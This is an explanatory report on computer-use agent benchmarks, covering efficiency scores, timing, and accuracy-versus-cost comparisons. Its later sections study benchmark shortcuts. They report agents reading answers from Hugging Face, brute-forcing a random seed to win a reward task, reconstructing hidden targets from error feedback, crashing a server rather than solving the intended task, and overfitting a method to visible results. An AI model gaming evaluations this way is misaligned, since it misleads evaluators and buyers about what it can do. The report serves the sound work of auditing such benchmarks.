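*OSWorld-Human* measured efficiency by determining how many steps each OSWorld task needs. Two computer science graduate students wrote a reference series of actions for each of the 369 tasks, checked each other's work and carried out the actions on the virtual machine to confirm that each series passed. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, which they thought were beyond a typical user.

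Each task has two reference counts. In the single-action count, every click or text entry is a step. In the grouped count, several actions are one step if a person could do them all from the same screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Spreadsheet tasks needed an average of 13.6 single actions, or 5.9 grouped steps.

The study's weighted efficiency score has two parts. For a task *t*, let *h* be the reference number of steps, *a* the agent's number and *S* the agent's step limit. Let *r* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over *N* tasks,

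WES⁺ = (1/*N*) Σ *r* × *h*/*a*

WES⁻ = −(1/*N*) Σ (1 − *r*) × *a*/*S*.

An agent that completes a 5-step task in 20 steps earns 0.25 for it instead of 1. The second part penalizes slow failures. The paper writes both formulas as sums, but its stated ranges of 0 to 1 and 0 to −1 make sense only for averages.

Both parts have weaknesses. An agent that replaces a dozen clicks with one script can use fewer steps than the reference and earn more than 1 on a task. Since each agent has its own step limit, a failure after 50 steps loses a full point under a limit of 50 but half a point under a limit of 100. An agent can also get a high WES⁻ by giving up early. The best WES⁻, −0.16, came from a model that completed only 24.6% of the tasks.

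The study applied the score to 16 agents on the OSWorld leaderboard in 2025. Its summary contrasts a 42.5% success rate with a 17.4% score on the stricter, grouped version, but these numbers come from different agents. UI-TARS-1.5 fell from 42.5% to 14.3%, and Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 17.4%.

*OSWorld-Human* concludes that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary, while the later manuscript's abstract gives 1.5 to 2.4. The second range matches the results of dividing Agent S2's success rate by its single-action score and by its grouped score. This method tends to understate the average excess. If an agent completed one task in the reference number of steps and another in four times that number, its average efficiency would be 0.625, which implies 1.6 times the necessary steps, but the true average is 2.5 times.

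The reference counts are uncertain too. The later manuscript of *OSWorld-Human* lowered them, for example from 5.9 to 4.5 groups for spreadsheet tasks, but reported the same efficiency scores, which should have fallen as a result.

Model calls took most of the time in GTA1, as they did in Agent S2. In the later manuscript's timings, planning took 75% of GTA1's time and judging the plans took 23%, while taking screenshots and performing actions took about 1%. Steps late in a run could take three times as long as early ones. One task, creating a user account with restricted access, took Agent S2 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 54 steps and almost twice as long.

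Sending the accessibility tree along with the screenshot often made runs slower. The tree took 3 to 26 seconds to generate and could add thousands of tokens to each call. With the tree, Agent S2 went from 21 steps to its limit of 50 on a word-processing task, but from 49 steps to 17 on an image-editing task. The study included only one task per application, which is too few to establish where the tree helps.

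These agent results are out of date because the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and o3. GPT-6 Astra at low effort averages about 90 seconds per task on the OSWorld tasks in cua-speedrun.

### How cua-speedrun times a run

In cua-speedrun, the clock starts when the agent receives the instruction. By then, the virtual machine is running, the task's files are in place and any model the evaluators host themselves has loaded. The clock stops when the agent ends the run or reaches a limit on steps or time. The measured time doesn't include waiting for a free machine or checking the result. The platform retries the run if the infrastructure fails, but if the agent fails, the run ends and the checker scores it.

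The platform keeps the agent and the desktop in separate sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. Aggarwal and colleagues define environment time as the time the desktop's server records for performing actions and returning screenshots. They subtract it from the full task time to get agent time, which covers model calls and the harness's own processing. Environment time includes any waits the agent requests, perhaps for a window to open, but they list these separately because the agent chose them. In five repeated tests of GPT-6 Astra at low effort, the average task took 89.5 seconds, made up of 75.7 seconds of agent time and 13.8 seconds of environment time, of which only 1.1 seconds were requested waits.

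Times from different set-ups are hard to compare because the infrastructure adds its own delays. OSWorld's standard software pauses for two seconds after every action, which adds a minute over 30 single-action steps. An evaluator who shortened the pauses could report a lower environment time without improving the agent.

Subtracting environment time doesn't fully solve this, because the infrastructure also changes what the agent does. When Aggarwal and colleagues made the desktop respond almost instantly, GPT-6 Astra took more steps and more time overall, partly because screenshots arrived before programs had updated. Comparing agents' speeds therefore requires running them all on the same infrastructure.

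Input errors can also waste an agent's time. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 94 kinds of keyboard and mouse input through a common set-up based on pyautogui, and 11 failed. In one case, typing "<" produced ">". A Gemini harness also scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down. An agent may spend several steps recovering from such an error, and the extra time would be wrongly attributed to the model. The researchers corrected these faults before running their comparisons. They also removed OSWorld tasks that depend on live public websites, which left 295 of the original 369.

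Commercial models run on their providers' servers, so cua-speedrun could not hold the models' speed constant. Agent time therefore includes any delay at the provider, and the same model could get a different time in a later test even if nothing in cua-speedrun changed.

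## What do comparisons of accuracy, cost and speed show?

Researchers who measure both cost and accuracy have repeatedly found that the most expensive agent is seldom the best value and often isn't the most accurate. The largest of these comparisons covers AI agents in general. Newer ones cover computer use specifically, and some also measure how long agents take.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

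Princeton researchers followed *AI Agents That Matter* with a leaderboard that gives a cost for every score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The leaderboard's software runs any agent that has a simple Python interface, spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, and logs the tokens and cost of each model call. Earlier results were hard to compare because, on seven of the nine benchmarks, nobody had tested more than three of these models in the same harness.

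The nine benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific computing and customer service. Agents operate a browser in two of them, Online Mind2Web and AssistantBench, but none covers desktop applications. The results are also old. Kapoor and colleagues first published them in October 2025, and the strongest models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Opus 4.1, the most expensive model, was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost for only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token, was on seven of the frontiers. An agent can be on a frontier even if its accuracy is low. Kapoor and colleagues start each frontier at zero accuracy and zero cost, because a buyer can always decline to use an agent, so the agent with the most accuracy per dollar is always on the frontier, however few tasks it completes.

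Some of these results depended on prices at the time. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers plotted accuracy against tokens, but for only one when they plotted it against cost in dollars. They also note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

For Online Mind2Web, Princeton University's *HAL* page lists GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness at 42.3% accuracy for $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness at 40.0% for $1,577. The Claude set-up cost almost ten times as much per completed task. Kapoor and colleagues use this example to show how much the harness matters, but the model differed too, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness alone. They also found that OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct and Claude models did better in Browser-Use, so testing every model in just one of these harnesses would have favored one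 company's models.

Letting models write out more reasoning before they act often did not improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared a lower and a higher reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of them. For the Claude models, the higher setting allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens, so this result may not hold for the much larger budgets that newer models use.

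The leaderboard has since grown to 26,597 runs, but Princeton University has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. One of the last additions was Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, it scored 77.8% for $87, or 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand. Opus 4.1 in an older harness had scored 51.1% for $412. The best results listed for Online Mind2Web come from models released in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well the best web agents of late 2026 perform.

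The leaderboard doesn't rank agents by speed. Kapoor and colleagues ran so many agents at once that they sometimes hit the providers' limits on requests, which would have distorted the times.

### Scores, dollars and seconds for computer use

Aggarwal and colleagues used their cua-speedrun platform to measure accuracy, cost and speed. They tested 56 configurations on 50 OSWorld tasks and 21 configurations on 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Each configuration is a model at one reasoning setting in one harness. The table lists the main configurations on the frontiers for time or cost. Scores include partial credit, and costs cover only model calls.

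| Benchmark | Model and reasoning setting | Score | Cost per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 61.8% | $0.01 | 74 |
| OSWorld | GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 81.6% | $0.03 | 161 |
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | $0.39 | 86 |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | $0.53 | 90 |
| OSWorld | Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | $0.11 | 127 |
| OSWorld | GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | $0.71 | 127 |
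| OSWorld 2.0 | Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 34.0% | $0.39 | 1,516 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 59.9% | $2.91 | 2,052 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, medium | 67.2% | $6.52 | 828 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, low | 68.2% | $6.34 | 904 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, high | 75.0% | $7.39 | 914 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 76.9% | $8.18 | 1,237 |

The leading agents are now so close in accuracy on OSWorld that cost and speed distinguish them better. Four configurations from three companies tied at 91.6%, which looks like a ceiling. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times at its low setting, it scored 91.6% in four of the runs, so the higher setting may not have improved its score. Six tasks did not earn full credit in any of the five runs. Some of them may be faulty, since Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks have serious errors.

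Gemini 3.8 Flash reached this apparent ceiling in the same time as Astra at its extra high setting, at 15% of the cost. Kimi K3, the strongest open model in the comparison, scored 89.6%, the same as Astra at its high setting, but took 444 seconds per task compared with Astra's 101. No open model was on a time or cost frontier for either benchmark.

The ranking changes on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting scored 35.3%, down from 91.6% on OSWorld. Claude Opus 5 at its low setting, one of the fastest accurate agents on OSWorld, scored 52.1% at $10.01 per task, making it less accurate and more expensive than Astra at any setting. Only Astra was on the time frontier. A buyer who relied on the OSWorld results could therefore choose a poor agent for longer tasks.

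Aggarwal and colleagues keep a configuration on the frontier unless another single configuration beats it. If users can also split tasks between configurations, Astra's low setting drops off the cost frontier for OSWorld 2.0. Sending 76% of the tasks to Astra at its high setting and the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium would cost $6.34 per task, the same as Astra's low setting, and score about 71.4% instead of 68.2%. But the average task would take about 1,180 seconds instead of 904, so a user who needs faster results might still prefer Astra's low setting.

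### Reasoning, screenshot speed and harnesses

Raising the reasoning setting of Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older Google model, from low to medium made it both more accurate and faster on OSWorld. Its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%, and its average time fell from 492 to 268 seconds. At the medium setting, it wrote more than twice as many tokens per task but made about 33 model calls instead of 56.

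The trajectories suggest that this was because the model often repeated failed actions at the low setting. For example, it kept trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it. Cost fell along with time, from $1.40 to $0.59 per task, probably because each unnecessary call also had to include the history of the run.

But more reasoning can waste time and money. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both the low and medium reasoning settings, but medium took twice as long and cost twice as much. On OSWorld 2.0, moving from low to medium added almost 25 points, while moving from medium to high added less than half a point and cost 72% more. The best setting therefore depends on the difficulty of the tasks as well as the model.

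Failed runs tend to be long, so a reasoning setting that prevents failures can lower the average time even if it doesn't speed up successful runs. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore also compared times on just the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that a model completed at every setting. Astra averaged 792 seconds at low, 753 at medium and 1,132 at extra high on 13 such tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 1,291 seconds at low and 3,025 at high on five. The samples are small, but they suggest that extra reasoning saves time mainly by preventing failures and otherwise tends to make runs longer.

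Another surprising result is that faster screenshots can make tasks slower and more expensive. The near-instant desktop that Aggarwal and colleagues built cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot to 2–28 milliseconds. With Astra at its low setting, the desktop's processing time fell from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but the total task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The cost per task rose from $0.53 to $0.91, while the score barely changed.

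Some screenshots in the trajectories came too early. In one run, Astra opened the Save As window and received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It asked for another one after 5.8 seconds, although a tenth of a second would have been enough. Across all tasks, Astra averaged 8.2 steps instead of 5.9 and asked for longer waits. The extra model calls and waits added about 22 seconds per task, more than the 12 seconds that the faster desktop saved. Aggarwal and colleagues say this happens because current models haven't been trained to work with desktops of different speeds. A model trained on fast desktops, or a harness that paused briefly after each action, might keep more of the time saved.

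The harness can also change which agent looks best. Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna on the same OSWorld tasks in OpenAI's Codex and in a simpler harness that calls the model directly.

| Reasoning setting | Simple harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 61.8%, 74 seconds, 1.1 cents | 75.6%, 145 seconds, 2.5 cents |
| Medium | 75.6%, 119 seconds, 1.9 cents | 67.6%, 189 seconds, 3.5 cents |
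| High | 81.6%, 161 seconds, 2.9 cents | 79.6%, 325 seconds, 7.6 cents |

Codex was more accurate at the low setting, but the simple harness was more accurate, faster and cheaper at the other two. Some of this may be chance, since one task is worth two points and there is no obvious reason for Luna's score in Codex to fall eight points from low to medium. Still, someone who tested only the low setting would have recommended Codex for its accuracy, while someone who tested only medium would have rejected it.

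Muse Spark 1.3's reported scores on OSWorld 2.0 differ widely between evaluators. In cua-speedrun, it scored between 31.5% and 34.0% at all five reasoning settings. Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard lists it at 69.56% partial credit with maximum reasoning. The task sets differ, but that alone seems unlikely to double a score, and more reasoning didn't help the model in cua-speedrun. The harness may explain much of the gap. If so, the model's place on the cost frontier depends as much on the harness as on the model.

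### Tokens and dollars on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0*, released in June 2026, also compared accuracy with spending. The table combines its results with the cost per completed task. MiniMax M3 took one action per call, while the other models could take several.

| Model | Success rate | Partial credit | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 70,800 | $2.40 | $52 |
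| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,100 | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $33.60 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72.40 | $351 |

GPT-5.5 used about 2,900 output tokens for each percentage point of its success rate. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 took about 22,000 more tokens for each additional point, and moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 took about 31,000. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that each additional point takes roughly ten times as many tokens near the top. But this compares different models, so it doesn't predict what one agent would gain from a larger budget. GPT-5.5's success rate stayed near 14% whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps.

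Counting output tokens also makes GPT-5.5 look more economical than it was. It wrote a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.7 but cost three quarters as much. MiniMax M3 wrote nearly twice as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but cost less than a tenth as much. The count leaves out the price of each token and the input, which can make up most of the cost of a long run. Step counts would be even more misleading, because Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps per task and MiniMax M3 averaged 327.

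Few developers have published costs for their newer computer-use agents. Steel.dev, which collects reported results, lists an agent called Sai at $15.70 per task, with 73.0% partial credit and a 28.25% success rate. That works out to about $56 per completed task, far less than for any Claude or GPT model in the table. Simular, which developed Sai and helped create the benchmark, reported these figures itself, so an independent run would be useful.

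OpenAI published times instead of costs when it launched GPT-6 Astra. In its simulations of response times on OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task to score 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes to score 65.7%. In cua-speedrun, Astra took 14 to 21 minutes. Differences in the tasks, the reasoning settings and the method could all contribute to the gap, so a buyer shouldn't compare the two sets of times.

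### Choosing an agent

The cheapest agent per completed task isn't always the best choice, because failures can be expensive. Let *c* be the cost of running an agent on a task, *q* the probability that it succeeds and *L* the loss if it fails. The expected cost per task is

*c* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

The next table applies this formula to the June results, using the success rate as *q*. The "no agent" column assumes that a failure costs the same as never trying, as it would if a person then had to do the whole job.

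| Loss from a failure | No agent | MiniMax M3 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $98 | $113 | $115 | $152 |
| $500 | $500 | $479 | $461 | $443 | $469 |
| $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,864 | $2,636 | $2,488 | $2,454 |

The best choice changes from MiniMax M3 to Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 as the loss grows. Two agents have the same expected cost when

*L* = (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/(*q*₂ − *q*₁).

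By this calculation, MiniMax M3 becomes worth using when a failure costs more than about $52. Opus 4.7 becomes the better choice above about $229, and Opus 4.8 above about $1,600. GPT-5.5 is never the cheapest. The $1,600 threshold is very uncertain because the two Claude models' results differ by fewer than three tasks out of 108. If their true success rates differed by five percentage points, the threshold would be about $780.

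For ordinary office work, *L* could be low. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 1.6 hours, which costs $80 at $50 an hour. If a failure means only that a person has to do the task, the expected cost of using Opus 4.7 is about $99, so it would be cheaper to give the task to a person from the start. Sai's expected cost would be about $73, based on Simular's reported figures. The calculation leaves out the cost of checking the agent's work and any damage from a failure, such as a false expense claim, which would make using an agent less attractive than the table suggests.

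In the formula, *q* must be the success rate, which a partial-credit score does not measure. Suppose a buyer who faces a $500 loss uses partial credit for *q*. GPT-5.5 would then appear to be the best choice, with an expected cost of $278, but its actual expected cost is $461, and Opus 4.7 would be cheaper at $443.

Even for one model, partial credit and success rate can move in opposite directions. On Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, raising the reasoning setting of Claude Opus 5 from high to extra high increased its partial credit from 68.92% to 73.11% but lowered its success rate from 36.89% to 33.33%. This limits how a buyer can use cua-speedrun's main tables, which give only partial-credit scores. Aggarwal and colleagues do report, however, that Astra at its low setting fully completed 87.2% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with a partial-credit score of 90.8%. The gap could be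 much larger on OSWorld 2.0, where each task has many more checkpoints.

### The cost of evaluation

At June prices, running Opus 4.8 once on all 108 OSWorld 2.0 tasks would cost about $7,800 in model calls, and running GPT-5.5 would cost about $2,750. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the average evaluation cost ranged from $13 on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that running it would cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined.

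The cost of evaluation leaves gaps in the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues had to test Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the most expensive model on Online Mind2Web, so the leaderboard has no result for the more expensive model on that benchmark. Aggarwal and colleagues say that cost kept them from testing every combination of model, harness, reasoning setting and benchmark.

Aggarwal and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by choosing a smaller set of tasks that would give nearly the same results. They described each task by how a group of agents had performed on it, using each agent's partial-credit score and whether it fully completed the task. Two tasks are similar if the same agents did well and badly on them. If every agent passed two tasks, testing new agents on both would probably add little information compared with testing them on one.

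Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the distance between the results for tasks *i* and *j*. To choose a set *S* of *K* tasks from a benchmark of *N*, the researchers looked for the set with the lowest value of

(2/*KN*) Σ *D*ᵢⱼ (*i* in *S*, *j* in the whole benchmark) − (1/*K*²) Σ *D*ᵢⱼ (*i* and *j* both in *S*).

The first part of the formula is twice the average distance between the chosen tasks and the whole benchmark, so it is low when the chosen tasks are typical. The second part subtracts the average distance among the chosen tasks, so the value is lower when they are more varied. The full formula also has a term and a scaling factor that are the same for every set. The search started from 100 different sets, kept swapping one task for another as long as the value fell, and then selected the set with the lowest value.

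Aggarwal and colleagues decided how many tasks they needed by leaving out one model at a time, choosing tasks using the other models' results, and checking how well those tasks predicted the missing model's score on the full benchmark. They picked the smallest number of tasks that kept the ranking of models nearly the same (a rank correlation of at least 0.95). They also required the correlation to stay that high with one task more or fewer, to guard against a lucky choice.

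The method picked 50 of the 295 eligible OSWorld tasks, which took 15% as long to run as the full set. It saved much less on OSWorld 2.0, where it needed 52 of 63 tasks. On CUA-World, a benchmark of long tasks in specialized software, it needed 26 of 143.

The small OSWorld set can separate strong models from weak ones, but it may not be able to rank the leaders. Its predicted scores were off by an average of 2.2 points with 50 tasks but by more than 4 points with 49 or 51, so the lower figure is probably partly luck. Many of the leading configurations in cua-speedrun are within 4 points of each other. The high rank correlation came from nine models that are much easier to put in order because they differ widely in strength, from a small Qwen model to Claude Sonnet 5.

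Aggarwal and colleagues also asked a coding agent to find a better selection method for OSWorld 2.0. The agent tried 34 methods and could see how well each predicted the scores of six models. It reduced the average error on those six from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers hid from the agent, the error rose from 3.90 points to 4.00.

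## What counts as a shortcut?

The coding agent that looked for a better way to choose tasks did what the researchers asked and got a near-perfect result. But the result didn't measure how well the method would predict a new model's score, which was what the researchers cared about.

A shortcut is a way to earn credit that doesn't require the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The agent's intent doesn't matter. NIST's *Background*, a page on cheating in AI evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, likewise treats a measurement as invalid if the solution goes against the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. If two agents download the answer to a task and only one believes this is allowed, neither score is evidence that the agent can do the task. NIST treats a model's willingness to go against the spirit of its instructions as a separate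 problem.

The definition also doesn't depend on whether the agent broke a rule. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that ordinary searching, caching and file reading can invalidate a score even when they break no rule. Conversely, an agent that edits a file outside its permitted area has broken a rule, but its score is misleading only if the edit inflated it.

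Shao and colleagues say that a benchmark has protocol validity if the intended ability is necessary to earn the score. The protocol is everything between the task and the score: the agent's environment, the information it can get, the rule that assigns credit, and the evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way. A benchmark can have good tasks and a sensible metric and still lack protocol validity. For example, if the answers are in a folder the agent can open, it may earn a high score just by reading them.

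*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) divides validity into two conditions. An agent should complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and it should get credit if and only if it completes the task. A shortcut violates the "only if" part of either condition, because the agent gets credit without the ability. A checker that rejects correct work violates the "if" part of the second condition and makes the score too low.

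### From exposure to a misleading score

In Shao and colleagues' account, the benchmark exposes information or control that can raise the score, the agent uses it, and the score then overstates the agent's ability.

All three steps occurred in a task from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems. The agent had to search for a short sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any 16 numbers in order. The task description identified a known, publicly available solution with 60 comparisons. The agent wrote out that solution without any sign of a search and received full marks.

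In another AutoLab task, the agent had to write fast code to combine two database tables. The expected results were in a folder the agent could read, so a program that just returned them would have passed almost instantly. But the agent never opened those files, and it wrote a program that actually combined the tables. Its score is therefore valid, though the benchmark's designers should still fix the flaw.

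Reading a hidden file doesn't prove that an agent's score is inflated. When Shao and colleagues tested their audit method, it correctly did not flag runs where an agent had read a file of held-out data but hadn't used it in its submission. An agent might also copy hidden labels into its answer but receive no credit for them, which leaves its score no higher.

A score can also be misleading when the agent exploits nothing. In WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks, one agent read a book chapter it had to summarize and then stopped without writing a summary. The scoring software gave the empty answer full marks, even though its validity check had flagged it as invalid.

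### The inflation gap

Shao and colleagues measure the effect of a shortcut with the inflation gap, which they call the Mislead gap:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended).

*S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut, and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In one of their constructed tests, a program had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The software that produced the data always listed causes before their effects. A program that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it, so

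*G* = 0.639 − 0.018 = 0.621.

About 97% of the higher score came from the order of the list.

The gap can be smaller than the share of tasks on which an agent takes a shortcut. Suppose an agent downloads the finished file on 20 of 100 tasks and passes them all, but could have done 15 of them without the download. The shortcut inflates its success rate by 5 percentage points. A weaker agent that could have done none of the 20 would gain 20 points from the same downloads. Shortcuts can therefore make two agents look closer in ability than they are.

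*S*(intended) is often hard to find. An evaluator can close the shortcut and run the tasks again, but this may also remove legitimate help. For example, blocking the internet to prevent downloads would also stop an agent from looking up how a menu works, and any points lost that way would wrongly count as inflation.

Comparing separate groups of runs has a different weakness, because the groups may differ in task difficulty. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but if the two groups contained different mixes of questions, some of the 0.447 gap could reflect difficulty. They had a usable comparison for only five cases, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00, and they don't present these as averages for whole benchmarks.

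### Five sources of exposure

Shao and colleagues group exposures by where they enter the protocol: public answers, hidden state, predictable task generation, feedback, and the scoring process. Most of their own examples come from coding and research, but every group except feedback has documented computer-use examples.

Agents with internet access can search for publicly available answers. In logs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found many agents taking shortcuts, such as looking up the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and reading the correct answer there. The logs covered four benchmarks, including the web benchmark AssistantBench. Agents could similarly look up OSWorld's task files, which are public.

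Hidden state is information in the agent's environment that the designers meant to withhold. In WebArena, the browser could open files on the computer it was running on, and some of those files showed how the tasks were configured. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists answers shipped with the test as one of WebArena's two major flaws.

When task generation is predictable, an agent can infer what it was supposed to discover. In one test, an agent had to learn by trial and error which option gave the highest reward. Instead, it tried about 200,000 starting values for the random-number generator until one reproduced the first round. It could then pick the best option every time, which gave it a perfect score, compared with about 0.4 for an honest strategy. OSWorld is predictable in a simpler way, because each task always starts from the same state.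 *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) showed that a script can exploit this by repeating recorded actions without looking at the screen.

Feedback becomes an exposure when scores or error messages gradually reveal a hidden target. On the benchmark EdgeBench, an agent reconstructed the hidden targets by making more than 400 submissions and using the errors reported for each case. Shao and colleagues give no computer-use example. An OSWorld agent gets no score during a run, but a developer who runs the benchmark repeatedly could learn from seeing which tasks pass.

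The scoring process is vulnerable if the agent can influence the checker or get credit for an invalid result. Wang and colleagues say OSWorld's major flaw is that it trusts output the agent can affect. One of WebArena's major flaws is weak text matching. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes an agent that had to calculate how long a route would take. It answered "45 + 8 minutes" and passed, although the correct answer was 63 minutes.

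### Agents, developers and faulty checkers

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. Their examples come from logs at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one, agents crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specific security flaw in the task. This definition works for finding misbehavior during runs, but it leaves out both shortcuts that developers build into an agent beforehand and credit that an agent gets because of a faulty checker.

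In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues describe a shortcut built by developers. They found that the developers of an agent called STeP had written rules for the specific tasks in the WebArena benchmark. In 2024, STeP led the WebArena leaderboard with an accuracy of 35.8%, more than twice that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over ten points ahead of the next agent on the leaderboard.

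For example, several tasks involve opening a user's profile on WebArena's copy of Reddit. STeP's rule was to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address, so the agent didn't have to navigate the site to find the profile. The rule would fail if the site changed its address format. If a task needed 24 such rules, and each worked 99% of the time independently of the others, the task would fail about 21% of the time.

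Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse STeP's developers of wrongdoing. The developers wanted to build reusable routines for tasks they knew in advance, and the rules make sense for that purpose. A company that automates a few fixed jobs on its own website might want an agent like this. But a buyer would be wrong to take the score as evidence that STeP could handle unfamiliar websites. Kapoor and colleagues expect its accuracy there to be drastically lower, because none of the rules would apply.

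Whether STeP took a shortcut therefore depends on what WebArena is supposed to measure, which its designers didn't make clear. Their emphasis on realistic and varied tasks suggests that they wanted to test web use in general. If so, they needed some tasks kept hidden from agent developers, and WebArena had none. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark designers responsible for preventing such shortcuts, because preventing them in the benchmark is much easier than checking every agent for them.

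Wei and colleagues used a newer version, WebArena-Verified, which has audited tasks and reference answers, and more reliable checkers. These repairs should reduce scoring errors, but they alone wouldn't stop a developer from writing rules for familiar sites. The problem extends beyond STeP. DebugML's *agentic safety testing*, which presents a tool for finding misconduct across many trajectories, reports widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

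Faulty checkers can give credit to an agent with no strategy. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* describes an agent that returned nothing and still passed tasks meant to test whether it could look up information and interpret ticket rules. The remedy is to repair the benchmark, since the agent did nothing to exploit it.

Checkers also make mistakes that lower scores. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for instance, was a question about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

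Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 failed OSWorld runs and found that the checker had rejected valid work in 8 of them, or 14%. If that rate applied to an agent with an official success rate of 70%, correcting these errors would raise its score by about four points. But they reviewed no successful runs, so their audit can't show how often the checker accepted invalid work. Checker errors could therefore raise or lower OSWorld scores overall.

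### Guessing, searching and caching

Whether an action is a shortcut can depend on how the task is defined. An agent that knows how a site forms its addresses might guess the address of a profile page, as a person might. If it then checks the page, it has arguably shown skill at using the web. But an agent that guesses the final answer may get credit without finding any evidence for it.

AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models sometimes found the right information but didn't answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient.

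Agents can also answer from memory. WebVoyager is a benchmark of 643 tasks on real websites. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 15% of these tasks have answers that a model probably knows already or could find with a simple search, such as the world record for the men's 100-meter sprint. A correct answer from memory may satisfy the user, but it is no evidence that the agent can operate a website.

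Web search can be a shortcut even if the agent finds the answer during the run. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a simple agent that wrote a Google query, opened a result and looked for the answer, but did nothing else on the site. It completed 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22% of 100 Online Mind2Web tasks. On Online Mind2Web, it completed nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones. Xue and colleagues wanted to measure how well full web agents navigated websites, so they told those agents not to use Google.

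Akkil and colleagues dealt with the problem by naming the permitted website in each task. One task in the original WebVoyager is to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and at least four stars. Their version specifies allrecipes.com, and a recipe from any other site counts as a failure. But in one of their new tasks, the agent has to find an Adobe earnings release starting from any search engine, so searching the web, which is a shortcut in the lasagna task, is part of this one.

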